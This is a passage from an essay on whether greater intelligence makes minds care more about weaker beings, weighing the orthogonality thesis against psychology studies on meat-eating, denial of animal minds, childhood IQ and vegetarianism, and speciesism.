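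Aaronson objects to the practical version of orthogonality. If learning only makes people better at getting what they already want, education does not improve anyone morally, and we should prefer that people whose values we dislike stay ignorant. He believes that education has improved people's goals as well as their abilities, widening their empathy and helping to end slavery.

He offers the Second World War as evidence, calling it a civilisation-scale test of the thesis. He argues that the best scientists mostly despised Nazism, while the academics who supported it were mostly second-rate, with a few exceptions such as the physicist Werner Heisenberg. This is weak evidence, because many of the scientists he lists were Jewish and needed no special moral insight to oppose Hitler. Armstrong's own list includes the physicist Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate and committed Nazi, and Shirō Ishii,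 who ran Japan's wartime experiments on prisoners. Both writers picked their examples, so neither list shows how common such people were.

Aaronson's dilemma also leaves room for another position. Education might improve people because it informs sympathies they already have, as with the cook who minded causing pain, or because schools teach kindness directly. Someone could therefore believe that education makes humans better and still expect no similar improvement in a mind without those sympathies. But his point does count against anyone who extends the causal claim to humans without evidence.

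### What people expect of an intelligent machine

Most people seem to share Aaronson's expectation. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Simon Myers and Jim Everett report nine studies with a total of 3,895 British adults. In one, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. The character began with very low intelligence, then became superhumanly intelligent through a scientific breakthrough. The researchers told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are.

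Participants rated the character before and after the change on seven-point scales. Ratings of moral competence, such as understanding norms and predicting harm, rose by about 2.4 points for both Tom and the AI, which is consistent with the orthogonality thesis. But ratings of moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm, also rose, by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for the AI. In the final study, Myers and Everett asked directly how the change in intelligence would affect the character, and people again expected more moral motivation. They also expected the AI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

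These results show what people believe, which may or may not be true. Myers and Everett point out that the thesis is compatible with a positive correlation between intelligence and morality in practice. They attribute the better moral performance of today's more capable AI systems largely to deliberate safety training. They also allow that evolution may have linked intelligence and morality in humans, in which case people may be applying to machines a rule they learned from other people.

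### What evidence about animals can show

Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* observes that many highly intelligent people who believe deeply in fairness and compassion give animals almost no moral weight. Even one such person would support the possibility claim by showing that high human intelligence can go with indifference to animals. But these people do care about other humans, and their intelligence is within the human range, so extending the conclusion to far greater minds requires an argument like Armstrong's.

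No correlation among humans could refute the claim that a highly intelligent agent might not care about weaker beings, because a correlation allows exceptions and one exception would prove the claim. Even if every intelligent human loved animals, the reason might be their shared evolutionary origin and human upbringing, which other minds might lack. Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster among all possible minds. He gives the example of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different but whose brains were almost identical in structure.

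*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out two ways to interpret this shared origin. Concern for others may depend on it, in which case minds with a different origin would lack that concern. Or high intelligence may arise only from a similar origin, in which case intelligent minds would mostly resemble humans. We cannot tell from human data which interpretation is correct.

Such data do bear on the other two claims. If cleverer people care more about animals, the correlation claim is false for humans. If the difference remains after researchers have ruled out upbringing and other confounders, the causal claim is probably false for humans too. But even a real causal effect might not carry over to other minds, as a simple model shows. Let *S* be how much someone minds the suffering of others and *K* how well they grasp that a particular animal suffers, and suppose that their concern for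 the animal is

*C* = *S* × *K*.

Suppose also that intelligence raises *K* but does not change *S*. For someone whose *S* is 0.5, raising *K* from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles concern from 0.2 to 0.4. For someone whose *S* is zero, concern stays at zero however much they understand. If *S* is negative, because the person enjoys others' suffering, concern becomes more negative as understanding grows. Since most humans have some sympathy, a survey would find that more intelligent people care more, and intelligence would be the cause. But Hume would still be right that reason had only directed an existing feeling.

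If understanding created concern by itself, so that *C* = *S* + *K*, a survey of ordinary people would show much the same pattern. The two models differ most clearly for people with almost no sympathy, such as psychopaths. Only the additive model predicts that cleverer psychopaths care more than other psychopaths do. Even psychopaths may be an imperfect test, since *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* states that its author knows of no human who lacks moral instincts entirely.

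A finding that more intelligent people are no kinder to animals would be stronger evidence about other minds than a finding that they are kinder. Humans have sympathy to build on, and many live in societies where arguments for kindness to animals are easy to find. If more intelligent people were still no kinder, there would be less reason to expect intelligence to produce kindness in a mind without sympathy or exposure to such arguments. However, humans also like the taste of meat and make money from selling it, and a mind with no such interests would have less reason to resist the arguments.

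## The view that intelligence serves the interests of the strong

Even if an intelligent agent could want almost anything, the ones we know best mostly want food, money, comfort and the good opinion of their group. Some people infer that intelligence mainly helps agents get what they already want. On this view, it gives the strong better methods and excuses for using the weak when they gain from doing so, and better ways to help the weak when they already care about them. For example, the same veterinary knowledge lets a surgeon repair a spaniel's hip and a company rear pigs in close confinement.

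The claim about methods is hard to dispute, and people who hold either of the other two views can accept it. The claim about excuses is more controversial because it depends on motivated reasoning, in which people reason toward the conclusion they want. Singer expects reasoning to expose bad justifications, but if people reason this way about the animals they use, reasoning can also produce bad justifications. Excuses matter only to a being with some concern to overcome, as a person who likes sheep but also likes eating lamb might have.

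### The meat paradox

Most people care about animals and don't want to harm them, yet most eat them. Psychologists call this conflict the meat paradox. In *A Structured Literature Review of the Meat Paradox*, Gradidge, Zawisza and colleagues (2021) cite a survey of 1,024 Americans in which 54% were very or somewhat concerned about the welfare of animals in food production. They also cite estimates that 90% to 97% of people eat meat.

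Someone who notices the conflict can give up meat, care less about animals, or avoid connecting the two, for example by believing that cows and pigs have little mental life and that killing them therefore does little harm. In Lewis's example of the witches, a change in factual belief changed what people did. Here, though, people may adopt a factual belief because it permits what they already do.

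### How eating meat affects beliefs about animals

Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, asked participants to eat dried beef or dried nuts and then make judgments about animals. Those who ate beef felt less obligation to show concern for animals in general and gave a cow a lower moral status. Eating beef also made people less likely to think the cow had the mental states needed to suffer, but only indirectly, through its effect on another measure.

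In the first study in *Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012), 63 meat-eating students in Australia rated 32 animals, from gorillas to houseflies, on ten mental capacities such as fear, pain, memory and planning. The higher an animal's ratings, the less willing the students were to eat it (a correlation of −0.42) and the more wrong they thought it was to eat it (0.80). These correlations fit motivated reasoning, but they could also arise because people avoid eating animals they believe to be clever.

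In the second study, an experiment, 66 meat-eaters saw pictures of a cow and a sheep. They read that one would be moved to other paddocks to graze, and rated it on 15 mental capacities. After an unrelated task, they read that the other would be slaughtered and sold as meat in supermarkets, and rated it on the same capacities. On a scale from 1 to 7, the grazing animal averaged 4.30 and the one bound for slaughter averaged 4.08. The grazing animal always came first, which could have lowered the second ratings, but 57 vegetarians who did the same task rated the two animals almost identically, at 5.06 and 5.07.

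In the third study, 120 students rated a cow or a sheep and later wrote an essay about how the other species becomes packaged meat. Some expected to taste that animal's meat afterwards and the rest expected to taste apples, with the food on the table as they wrote. The students then rated the second animal while the experimenters fetched plates. The average rating fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among those expecting meat, but barely changed among those expecting apples, from 4.40 to 4.38. Since both groups had just written about meat production, the food they expected to eat is the most likely cause of the difference.

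*Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first two studies with 959 meat-eaters recruited online. The more mind people attributed to an animal, the less willing they tended to be to eat it, with a correlation of −0.45, close to the original. The average mind rating fell from 4.81 for the grazing animal to 4.66 for the one bound for slaughter. This fall was 0.30 standard deviations of people's individual changes, compared with 0.40 in the original study. If those changes followed a bell curve, about 62% of people rated the animal bound for slaughter lower and 38% rated it higher.

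Jacobs and colleagues kept the fixed order and did not repeat the third study. But Tan, Bastian and Smillie varied the order in one study in *Meating of the Minds* (2024) and still found a fall from 4.84 to 4.64.

The effect therefore seems real but small. In all these experiments, the average rating stayed above the midpoint of the scale even for animals on their way to slaughter. Denying that animals have minds may also do little to keep people eating meat. When Jacobs and colleagues compared people instead of animals in the replication, those who saw more mind in animals were hardly less willing to eat them (a correlation of −0.06).

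The reason people deny minds is also uncertain. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that Festinger described. Gradidge and colleagues found that 70 of the 73 articles they reviewed fitted this account, but only five had measured discomfort directly. The other three suggested alternatives, such as that people hold contradictory views about meat without discomfort, or don't know about its harms. Gradidge and colleagues reply that dissonance could explain these findings too, since people might stay ignorant on purpose. But if the theory can explain both discomfort and its apparent absence, such findings do little to test it.

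One version of the theory is that people deny animal minds to protect their image of themselves as good. If so, reassuring them about their own worth should reduce the need for denial. *The ‘me’ in meat* tested this directly and found no evidence that such reassurance affected beliefs about animal minds.

### Ignoring and avoiding evidence

People can also accept that an animal is intelligent and give that no weight. In *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less*, Piazza and Loughnan (2016) ask why many Westerners are outraged by dog meat but comfortable with pork, even though dogs and pigs are both highly intelligent. According to a summary by Faunalytics, an animal advocacy research group, they ran three studies of how an animal's perceived intelligence relates to its moral standing, expecting intelligence to matter more for animals that participants did not think of as food.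 As their title indicates, they concluded that people give an animal's mind less weight when they eat that animal themselves.

Sentient Media's *New Study: How We Misjudge Animal Intelligence* describes a related experiment at the University of Kent on how people respond to new evidence. In it, 801 people rated 16 aspects of pigs' minds. Half then read statements suggesting that pigs are sentient, and half read statements suggesting that they are not. All of them knew that a third of the statements were false. Compared with what perfectly logical reasoning would produce, participants changed their ratings too little in response to evidence for pigs' minds and too much in response to evidence against them. The whole sample, which included vegetarians and vegans, showed this pattern, so a wish to keep eating pork may not be the reason.

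People can also avoid looking at the evidence. In *Appetite for Ignorance*, Droz and colleagues (2025) ran two studies to test whether eating meat changes what people want to know about its effects on animals, health and the environment. Eating beef caused people to avoid information about the environmental effects of cattle, but Droz and colleagues describe their overall findings as mixed. The findings therefore don't support the claim that meat-eaters generally avoid unwelcome facts.

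*Deliberate Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, which combines a laboratory experiment with data from university canteens, finds that people who avoid learning about intensive farming eat more meat as a result. When these people did receive the information, they responded particularly strongly, which suggests that they already had some concern for animals. However, the change in their behaviour disappeared after two weeks. Gradidge and colleagues describe a similar pattern in work by Séré de Lanauze and Siadou-Martin, whose participants lost their discomfort within two weeks as they came to doubt the information or compared eating meat with worse things.

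### Whether cleverer people make better excuses

These experiments show that people's interests can influence their beliefs about animals, but not that intelligence makes this worse. More intelligent people might be better at making excuses, better at noticing them, or no different from anyone else.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has studied this question for topics other than animals, through research on myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of what one already believes. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), Stanovich, West and Toplak conclude that the size of this bias has very little relation to intelligence. In one experiment, American students read that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same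 statistic about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students with above-average cognitive ability favoured their own country's car as much as the others did.

The same review describes earlier work by the psychologist David Perkins, who asked people to list arguments on an issue. More intelligent people listed more arguments, but intelligence was much less related to how many they listed against their own position. This is roughly what we would expect if intelligence supplied better excuses. But Stanovich and a colleague later ran a similar experiment and found no correlation between intelligence and the degree of bias.

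Most of this research used university students, whose scores vary less than those of the general population, which can hide a relationship. Ability does help when people know they should set their opinions aside. Abler students are better at accepting that "cigarettes are good for the health" follows from false premises when told to judge only the logic. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne et al., 2021) notes that people who score higher on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, also tend to score higher on measures of rationality. Clever people can therefore correct for some biases, but they don't always recognise when they need to.

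Tan and colleagues looked for such differences in beliefs about animals. They recruited 355 American meat-eaters for one study and 251 for another, leaving 311 and 232 after they excluded careless responses. They registered their main predictions before collecting data. Participants rated the minds of cows or pigs with and without a reminder that the animals suffer in meat production. They also answered questionnaires about themselves, including one on openness/intellect, a personality trait that covers interest in ideas and art and willingness to embrace uncertainty.

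In the first study, the reminder lowered mind ratings among people who scored low or average on openness/intellect, but had almost no effect on high scorers. If thoughtful people were especially good at making excuses, one would expect the opposite. However, Tan and colleagues tested 34 traits and subtraits without correcting for the number of tests. Seven results were significant, including those for openness/intellect and its intellect component, but chance alone could have produced one or two.

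They therefore predicted that intellect would matter again in the second study, but it did not. Openness did matter, which they had not predicted. People with better working memory and people who enjoy thinking rated animals' minds higher overall (correlations of 0.17 and 0.19), but the reminder did not affect them significantly differently from other people. All these measures were self-reports, so none is equivalent to an IQ test.

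The evidence does not support the idea that ability makes people deny animal minds more, and it weakly suggests that thoughtful people deny them less. Stanovich's results suggest that ability does not protect people much from bias either. The evidence is still consistent with a moderate version of the view, that clever people are about as biased as others but better able to act on their biases.

Comparing individuals could also miss the effect of one able person writing a defence that thousands of others repeat. Possible examples are Descartes' doctrine that animals are machines and Victorian scientists' defences of experiments on live animals.

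### What each view predicts

No evidence about humans could refute the orthogonality thesis itself, so the second view's predictions must come from the stronger causal claim that greater intelligence does not change what a mind ultimately cares about. If that claim is true, an agent's concern for weaker beings depends on what gave it its goals, such as evolution, upbringing or training.

People who think intelligence serves the strong can agree with this, but they also predict that concern will be greatest where the strong give up little by showing it, and weakest where they profit from using the weak. Here they disagree most clearly with Singer, who expects good arguments to prevail eventually, even against the interests of those who hear them. Pets and farm animals are a useful comparison, because protecting dogs from cruelty doesn't make food more expensive, while protecting farm animals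 can.

| Evidence | Reasoning widens concern | Intelligence leaves goals open | Intelligence serves the strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about animals people eat | Abler people resist convenient beliefs | No general pattern | Abler people are at least as biased |
| Childhood IQ and adult diet | Higher scorers more often give up meat | No link among people with similar upbringings | Little link, because giving up meat has a cost |
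| Reflection, education and attitudes | More concern among people who question their own views | Concern depends on what people learn to value | Kinder opinions, mainly where they cost little |
| Ethicists, vets and animal scientists | More concern than other people, and some change in conduct | Concern depends on who enters the profession and why | Opinions follow professional interests |
| History | Arguments extend protection even to profitable animals | Knowledge grows with or without kindness | Protection comes first where few people lose by it |
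| Comparisons between countries | More schooling brings better protection, eventually for farm animals too | Protection follows culture, not schooling as such | Pets gain protection while industrial farming grows |
| Other intelligent species | More concern in species that can reason together | Treatment follows each species' evolved motives | Better hunting, with help mainly where bonds exist |
| Language models | More capable models show more concern, even without training for it | Concern follows training | Concern follows the interests of developers and users |

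## Whether children with higher IQ are more likely to become vegetarians

The link between childhood IQ and adult diet is one test of the three views. In Britain, children with higher IQs have been more likely to become vegetarians, but the difference is small, and it is unclear how much of it comes from concern for animals.

### The 1970 British cohort

Gale and colleagues drew their 8,170 participants from an original group of 17,198 babies. The 366 who were vegetarian at 30 had a higher average IQ at age ten than the rest. Among men, vegetarians had averaged 106.1 and non-vegetarians 100.6. Among women, the averages were 104.0 and 99.0. Each gap is about a third of a standard deviation. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen vegetarian would outscore a randomly chosen non-vegetarian of the same sex about 60% of the time.

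Each additional 15 points of childhood IQ was associated with 1.38 times the odds of being vegetarian. When Gale and colleagues adjusted together for sex, parents' social class, and the participants' own social class at 30 and qualifications, the odds ratio fell to 1.20 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.36). Adjusting for earnings as well made no difference. The vegetarians were better qualified than the non-vegetarians but earned about the same.

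Many members of the original group dropped out before they turned 30, and those who stayed had scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests as children. Gale and colleagues think this would have caused little bias unless, among those who left, people with higher IQs were less likely to be vegetarian.

Of the 366 vegetarians, 123 said they ate fish or chicken. Their childhood IQs did not differ from those of the strict vegetarians, and excluding them barely changed the adjusted odds ratio (1.19). Gale and colleagues suggest that both groups have the same trait to different degrees. But if concern for animals were the main reason high scorers gave up meat, one might expect the strict vegetarians to have scored higher, especially since replacing beef with chicken kills more animals. The groups were small enough that the study could have missed a gap of two or three IQ points.

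Nine participants were vegan, and their average childhood IQ was 95.1, against 104.8 for the other vegetarians. An average based on nine people is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, so this is weak evidence that vegans, who give up the most animal products, are an exception to the link between higher IQ and vegetarianism.

### How much difference IQ makes

The unadjusted odds ratio of 1.38 can also be used to estimate how common vegetarianism is at each level of IQ. Let *p* be the chance that someone is vegetarian and *z* the number of standard deviations by which their childhood IQ is above 100. The model then says that

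*p* / (1 − *p*) = 0.0447 × 1.38ᶻ.

The number 0.0447 makes the average chance across the whole group equal the observed 4.5%. At an IQ of 100, *z* is zero and the chance is about 4.3%. This is slightly below 4.5% because the odds multiply, so high scorers raise the average more than low scorers reduce it. At an IQ of 70 the chance is about 2.3%, and at 130 it is about 7.8%.

Someone with an IQ of 130 is therefore more than three times as likely to be vegetarian as someone with an IQ of 70, but about 92% of people with an IQ of 130 eat meat. On the same model, more than a third of vegetarians have below-average IQs. If the adjusted ratio of 1.20 is closer to the effect of intelligence itself, the chance of being vegetarian rises only from about 3.1% at an IQ of 70 to 6.2% at 130. These figures assume that the odds grow by the same factor across the whole range, which is hard to check at the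 extremes because so few people have those IQs.

The difference is in the direction Singer would predict, but its size gives him less support, since nearly all of the people with the highest IQs in the group had heard of vegetarianism by 2000 and had not adopted it. Some of them may have shown concern for animals in ways the study did not record, such as buying free-range eggs.

### Kanazawa's cohorts and his explanation

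The evolutionary psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa found a larger gap in an older group of Britons, born in 1958. Those who were vegetarian at 42 had an average childhood IQ of 109.1, compared with 100.9 for those who ate meat. Both British groups reported their diets in about 2000, so a change in fashion between the two surveys can't explain why the gaps differ. In an American sample, Kanazawa found only a small gap, which disappeared once he controlled for the parents' education or for religion.

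Kanazawa's *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation* argues that general intelligence evolved to handle problems that were new to our ancestors, and that it helps people only with such problems. He later extended this idea to tastes and values, predicting that more intelligent people are more likely to adopt ones that early humans did not have. Vegetarianism is supposed to be an example because, as Big Think's *Are vegetarians smarter* summarizes the argument, people could not live on such a diet and survive natural selection until recently.

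If Kanazawa is right, the link between IQ and vegetarianism doesn't have to involve concern for animals. His theory also predicts that more intelligent people are more likely to be atheists, stay up late and listen to instrumental music, and supporters have applied it to alcohol, tobacco and drug use. The prediction about tobacco fits badly with the findings that Gale and colleagues cite, in which people with higher childhood IQ scores were less likely to start smoking and more likely to quit.

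What counts as new is also hard to define. A diet of lentils and tofu would have been new to early humans, but so would chicken from sheds of 30,000 birds. A 2012 review of Kanazawa's *The Intelligence Paradox* in Times Higher Education raised the same problem with marriage, which is new if it means a legal ceremony and very old if it means pairing up. The reviewer added that most of the evidence consists of weak associations from surveys that record more than 2,000 characteristics of each person. With so many to choose from, a researcher can easily find some that fit the theory.

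Other critics doubt the evolutionary premise. Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, cites a paradox identified by the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. Natural selection needs conditions that recur over many generations, so it is unclear how it could produce an ability designed for situations that have never happened before. *Evolutionary psychology and intelligence research cannot be integrated*, a reply to Kanazawa, argues that he confuses an ability all humans share with the differences between individuals. For example, humans evolved to walk on two legs, but this does not explain why some run faster than others.

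The American result is also a problem for a theory about human evolution, which should apply in the United States as well as in Britain. An explanation based on family and culture can easily allow for a difference between the two countries.

### What genetic studies add

*Genome-wide association study of vegetarianism in UK Biobank identifies association with VRK2* (Fensom, Smith-Byrne and colleagues, 2020) searched data on 367,198 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, for genetic variants that are more common among vegetarians, and found one. The study also compared the overall genetic pattern for vegetarianism with the patterns for 855 other traits. Vegetarianism had a positive genetic correlation with fluid intelligence, meaning that variants associated with being vegetarian also tended to be associated with higher fluid intelligence scores.

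This does not show that the same genes make people both clever and kind to animals. The variants might raise test scores, and higher scores might lead to more education and a social circle where vegetarianism is common. *Using genetic variation to disentangle the complex relationship between food intake* (Pirastu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2022) found evidence that education influences more than half of the 29 food habits studied, and that such indirect influences distort genetic correlations.

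Choice of partner can also produce a genetic correlation. *The Genetic Correlation between Height and IQ* reports that intelligent women tend to have taller partners. Their children can inherit variants for both traits, which then occur together in the population even if no gene affects both. In *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (2025) compared people within families, where chance decides which of a parent's variants each child receives. They found evidence that such mating patterns had inflated estimates of the genetic overlap between 22 pairs of traits. Estimates of the overlap between vegetarianism and intelligence could be inflated in the same way if vegetarians tend to have children with highly educated partners.

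The genetic influence on vegetarianism may be very small. *Genetics of vegetarianism* (Yaseen, Barnes and colleagues, 2023) compared 5,324 strict vegetarians in UK Biobank with 329,455 other participants. The researchers estimated that common genetic variants account for about 1.5% of the variation in who is vegetarian, with a confidence interval of 0.9% to 15.2%. A genetic correlation measures only how far the genetic influences on two traits overlap, so if those influences are small, even a strong correlation could explain little about why a particular person stopped eating meat.

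Studies also disagree about which individual genetic variants are linked to vegetarianism. Yaseen and colleagues found only one significant variant, and it was different from the one in the earlier study. Francis, Westerman and colleagues (2024), in *Gene-vegetarianism interactions in calcium, estimated glomerular filtration rate, and testosterone*, used a stricter definition of vegetarianism and found no significant variants.

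Their work also shows that the label is unreliable. Of 9,115 people who described themselves as vegetarian or vegan at least once, only 3,205 reported eating no meat or fish in either of two surveys and no major change of diet in the previous five years. In each round of one survey, between 10% and 14% of those who called themselves vegetarian said they had eaten meat or fish the day before.

### Why brighter children might give up meat

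Health is one possible motive. Gale and colleagues began their study to find out whether diet partly explains why children with higher IQ scores have less heart disease later in life. In the University of Southampton's press release about the study, *Children with a high IQ are more likely to become vegetarian* (2006), Gale suggested that brighter children grow up to think more about what they eat. They might be thinking of their own health or of the animals, but the interviewers asked participants only whether they were vegetarian and what they ate. Some of the vegetarians still ate fish and chicken, which would fit a health motive fairly well.

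The timing in the 1970 cohort counts against the idea that the diet affects the brain, though George Bernard Shaw, a vegetarian, wrote in 1890 that a mind of his calibre could not derive its nutriment from cows. Among the 3,795 participants for whom Gale and colleagues had earlier data, only 32% of those who were vegetarian at 30 had already been vegetarian at 16. Of those who were vegetarian at 16, 95% had become so after turning 11, when they had already taken the tests.

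Evidence from elsewhere gives Shaw little support. In *Vegetarian Diet during Pregnancy Is Not Associated with Poorer Cognitive Performance* (2019), Crozier, Godfrey and colleagues found no reliable difference in IQ between the six- and seven-year-old children of vegetarian and other mothers. The vegetarian mothers had slightly higher IQs than the other mothers. In *Plant-Based Diets and Cognitive Outcomes* (2025), Bigras, Mazzoli and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of adults, most of them middle-aged or old. The results were inconsistent, and none of the studies assigned people to a diet. Two of the studies followed people in Taiwan, and vegetarians had a higher risk of dementia in one but a lower risk of dementia or milder impairment in the other.

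Social surroundings are a stronger alternative explanation for the link between IQ and vegetarianism. In the 1970 cohort, 17% of the vegetarians worked in education, compared with 9% of other people, and vegetarians were more likely to agree that the government should redistribute income (50% compared with 41%). *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults*, a study of 7,070 members of the same cohort, found that those with higher ability at age ten held more liberal and less traditional views at 30, partly because they had gained more qualifications. Able children may have picked up vegetarianism along with these views from the culture they entered when they left home.

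Research on political opinions gives this explanation mixed support. According to PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts progressive views but only after college* (2026), a team led by psychologist Joshua Isen found that intelligence was related to progressive views only after people had been to college. Edwards (2024) found that intelligence predicted social liberalism even among members of the same family, which rules out many differences in upbringing as the cause. But siblings raised together may go to different universities or make different friends, so this comparison does not rule out the influence of the people they spend time with as adults.

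University cannot fully explain the link between IQ and vegetarianism, because the link appeared before anyone in the cohort was old enough to attend. Participants who were vegetarian at 16 had scored 4.1 points higher at age ten than those who were not. Family background might still have mattered, because Gale and colleagues adjusted for the parents' social class but not for their education or religion, and the gap disappeared in Kanazawa's American sample after controlling for these.

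Ian Deary, the only one of the four authors who had never been vegetarian, offered another explanation in the press release. He suggested that giving up meat might be one of several "more or less arbitrary cultural choices that clever people make". Personality studies give this some support. *Rethinking vegetarianism* cites an analysis of 15 studies in which vegetarians scored higher than meat-eaters on openness. *Minor and inconsistent differences in Big Five personality traits* notes, however, that more open people ate less meat in Estonian, German and Australian samples but more in a Swiss one.

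Intelligence could also lead to concern through openness. *Personality and Meat Consumption Among Romantic Partners in Daily Life* suggests that open people eat less meat because they are more likely to know and care about its effects on animals, health and the environment. A habit of reflective thinking, which the tests at age ten did not measure, might have a similar influence. The same analysis of 15 studies found that vegetarians were more agreeable, a trait that involves compassion. Compassion probably leads some people to give up meat, but the cohort data can't show whether the high scorers were more compassionate.

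### Where vegetarianism is an inherited custom

Deary's and Singer's explanations lead to different predictions. If clever people are simply more willing to depart from custom, as Deary suggests, we would expect them to be more likely than others to give up meat where most people eat it, and to start eating it where most people do not.

In much of India, families and religious communities pass down vegetarianism. Suppose that people with high IQ scores are somewhat more likely than others to abandon the diet they grew up with. They would then be overrepresented among vegetarians in a British town where everyone grew up eating meat, but among meat-eaters in an Indian village where everyone grew up vegetarian. The odds ratio for vegetarianism would be above 1 in the town and below 1 in the village, even if people in both places cared equally about animals.

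The two Indian studies that Bigras and colleagues reviewed do not settle whether children with higher IQ are more likely to become vegetarians. Both recorded diet and mental ability at the same time, and neither measured intelligence in childhood. Among 605 adults in Pune, vegetarians and others did not differ reliably in their rates of mild cognitive impairment, but among 404 women in rural Punjab, vegetarians had 1.77 times the odds of impairment.

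A more basic difficulty is that we can infer little about people's motives from a diet they inherited. A woman who has never eaten meat because her family considers it impure may care less about animals than a neighbour who eats chicken because his family always has. Vegetarianism is a better sign of concern in Britain, where most vegetarians grew up eating meat and chose to stop, though they may have done so for their health or because of the people around them. To compare concern in places with different customs, researchers need to ask people directly about animals, or study those who changed their diet and find out why.

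## Whether reflective thinking and education change attitudes to animals

Psychologists have asked people what humans owe animals and compared the answers with how those people reason and how much schooling they had. Reflective thinking and education are only weakly related to attitudes to animals, while empathy and dislike of hierarchy are related much more strongly. Still, a single class on the ethics of eating meat has changed what students say and what they buy.

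### What the Speciesism Scale measures

Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, developed a questionnaire called the Speciesism Scale. Respondents rate six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Two are general claims that animals always count for less than humans and that humans may use animals however they like. Three concern keeping animals in circuses, trading them like possessions, and doing medical experiments on them that nobody would do on a human. The last, which is scored in reverse, is that chimpanzees deserve some basic legal rights, such as protection from torture.

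The researchers took advice on the wording from Singer and other experts and tested 27 statements on 1,108 Americans before settling on these six. They preferred statements that did not depend on facts about animals' minds, because a mistake about those facts is not speciesism. The average score was 3.64, slightly more favourable to animals than the midpoint. Scores were stable over four weeks, with a correlation of 0.88 among the 333 people who answered twice.

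Statements about food followed a different pattern. Agreement that it is wrong to eat fish, or to consume milk and eggs, correlated only −0.35 with speciesism, and the final scale has no statement about eating animals. A person can therefore object to circuses and animal experiments, score close to 1, and still eat meat. The scale comes closer to measuring concern than a record of someone's diet does, but people can tick a box without giving anything up.

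### Empathy, hierarchy and open-mindedness

Caviola and colleagues gave the scale to 242 Americans along with several other questionnaires. One measured empathic concern, the tendency to feel for people in trouble, and another social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others. A third had 40 statements about actively open-minded thinking, including one that a person should always consider new possibilities.

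| Measure | Correlation with speciesism | Share of variation | Correlation after adjusting for social dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | −0.46 | 21% | −0.31 |
| Social dominance orientation | 0.42 | 18% | |
| Sexism | 0.41 | 17% | 0.20 |
| Racism | 0.32 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Political conservatism | 0.25 | 6% | 0.07 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.17 | 3% | 0.05 |
| Education | −0.02 | 0.04% | |

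Empathic concern accounts for about seven times as much of the variation in speciesism as open-minded thinking does. The correlation with open-minded thinking is also uncertain, because it did not meet the stricter significance threshold that Caviola and colleagues set to account for the many tests they ran. Most of the correlation arose because people who held their views dogmatically tended to be more speciesist (0.21). Willingness to imagine how things might have been different was unrelated to speciesism (0.03).

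Once the researchers adjusted for social dominance orientation, the link with open-minded thinking disappeared. To see why, let *a* be the correlation between speciesism and open-mindedness (−0.17), *b* the correlation between speciesism and social dominance (0.42), and *c* the correlation between open-mindedness and social dominance. The adjusted correlation is

(*a* − *bc*) / √((1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²)).

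For this to equal 0.05, *c* must be about −0.5. Open-minded people in the sample therefore tended fairly strongly to dislike hierarchy. That tendency alone would produce a correlation with speciesism of *bc*, or −0.21, which is more than enough to explain the −0.17.

Open-mindedness could still matter. People who question their own views may come to reject hierarchies among humans, and then the one that puts humans above animals. In that case, the adjustment removes the effect that Singer predicts. But the adjustment is right if people who grow up among egalitarians learn both to value open-mindedness and to side with animals. The adjustment for qualifications in the 1970 cohort was hard to interpret for the same reason.

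Much of the link between empathic concern and speciesism remained after the adjustment. Hume would have expected this, since he thought reasoning needs an existing feeling to work on. However, all these measures are self-reports. People who like to think of themselves as warm-hearted may give warm-hearted answers about both humans and chimpanzees, which would inflate the correlation. None of the questionnaires tests intelligence, so the study compares feelings with a style of thinking rather than with ability.

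### Why education shows so little

Education was almost unrelated to speciesism in this sample, which ranged from people who had not finished high school to people with graduate degrees. With 242 participants, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.15 and 0.11. Even a correlation of −0.15 would mean that education accounted for only about 2% of the differences in speciesism between people.

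Other research seems to conflict with this. *What We Know about the Public's Level of Concern*, a 2016 review of research on farm animal welfare in developed countries, reports that highly educated people eat less meat and buy more products with higher welfare standards, as do women, people with higher incomes and city dwellers. Money is an obvious explanation for the purchases, because higher-welfare products such as free-range eggs cost more. Diet can also be a poor guide to attitudes, as it was in the Sentience Institute's 2020 survey.

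The result fits poorly with two of the three views. If reasoning widens concern and schooling improves reasoning, people with more schooling should have been less speciesist. If intelligence serves the strong, educated people should at least hold kinder opinions on matters where hardly anyone has to give anything up, such as circuses or the torture of chimpanzees. The result fits best with the idea that concern depends on what people learn to value, and that American schools and colleges teach little about animals, whether for or against concern for them. But a single online sample is limited evidence, and years of schooling are a crude measure of how well someone reasons.

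### Reflective thinking and eating meat

The Cognitive Reflection Test is better suited to the question because it measures what people do rather than how they describe themselves. In one puzzle of this kind, you are running a race and pass the person in second place, and you have to say what place you are in now. Many people answer "first", but the correct answer is second.

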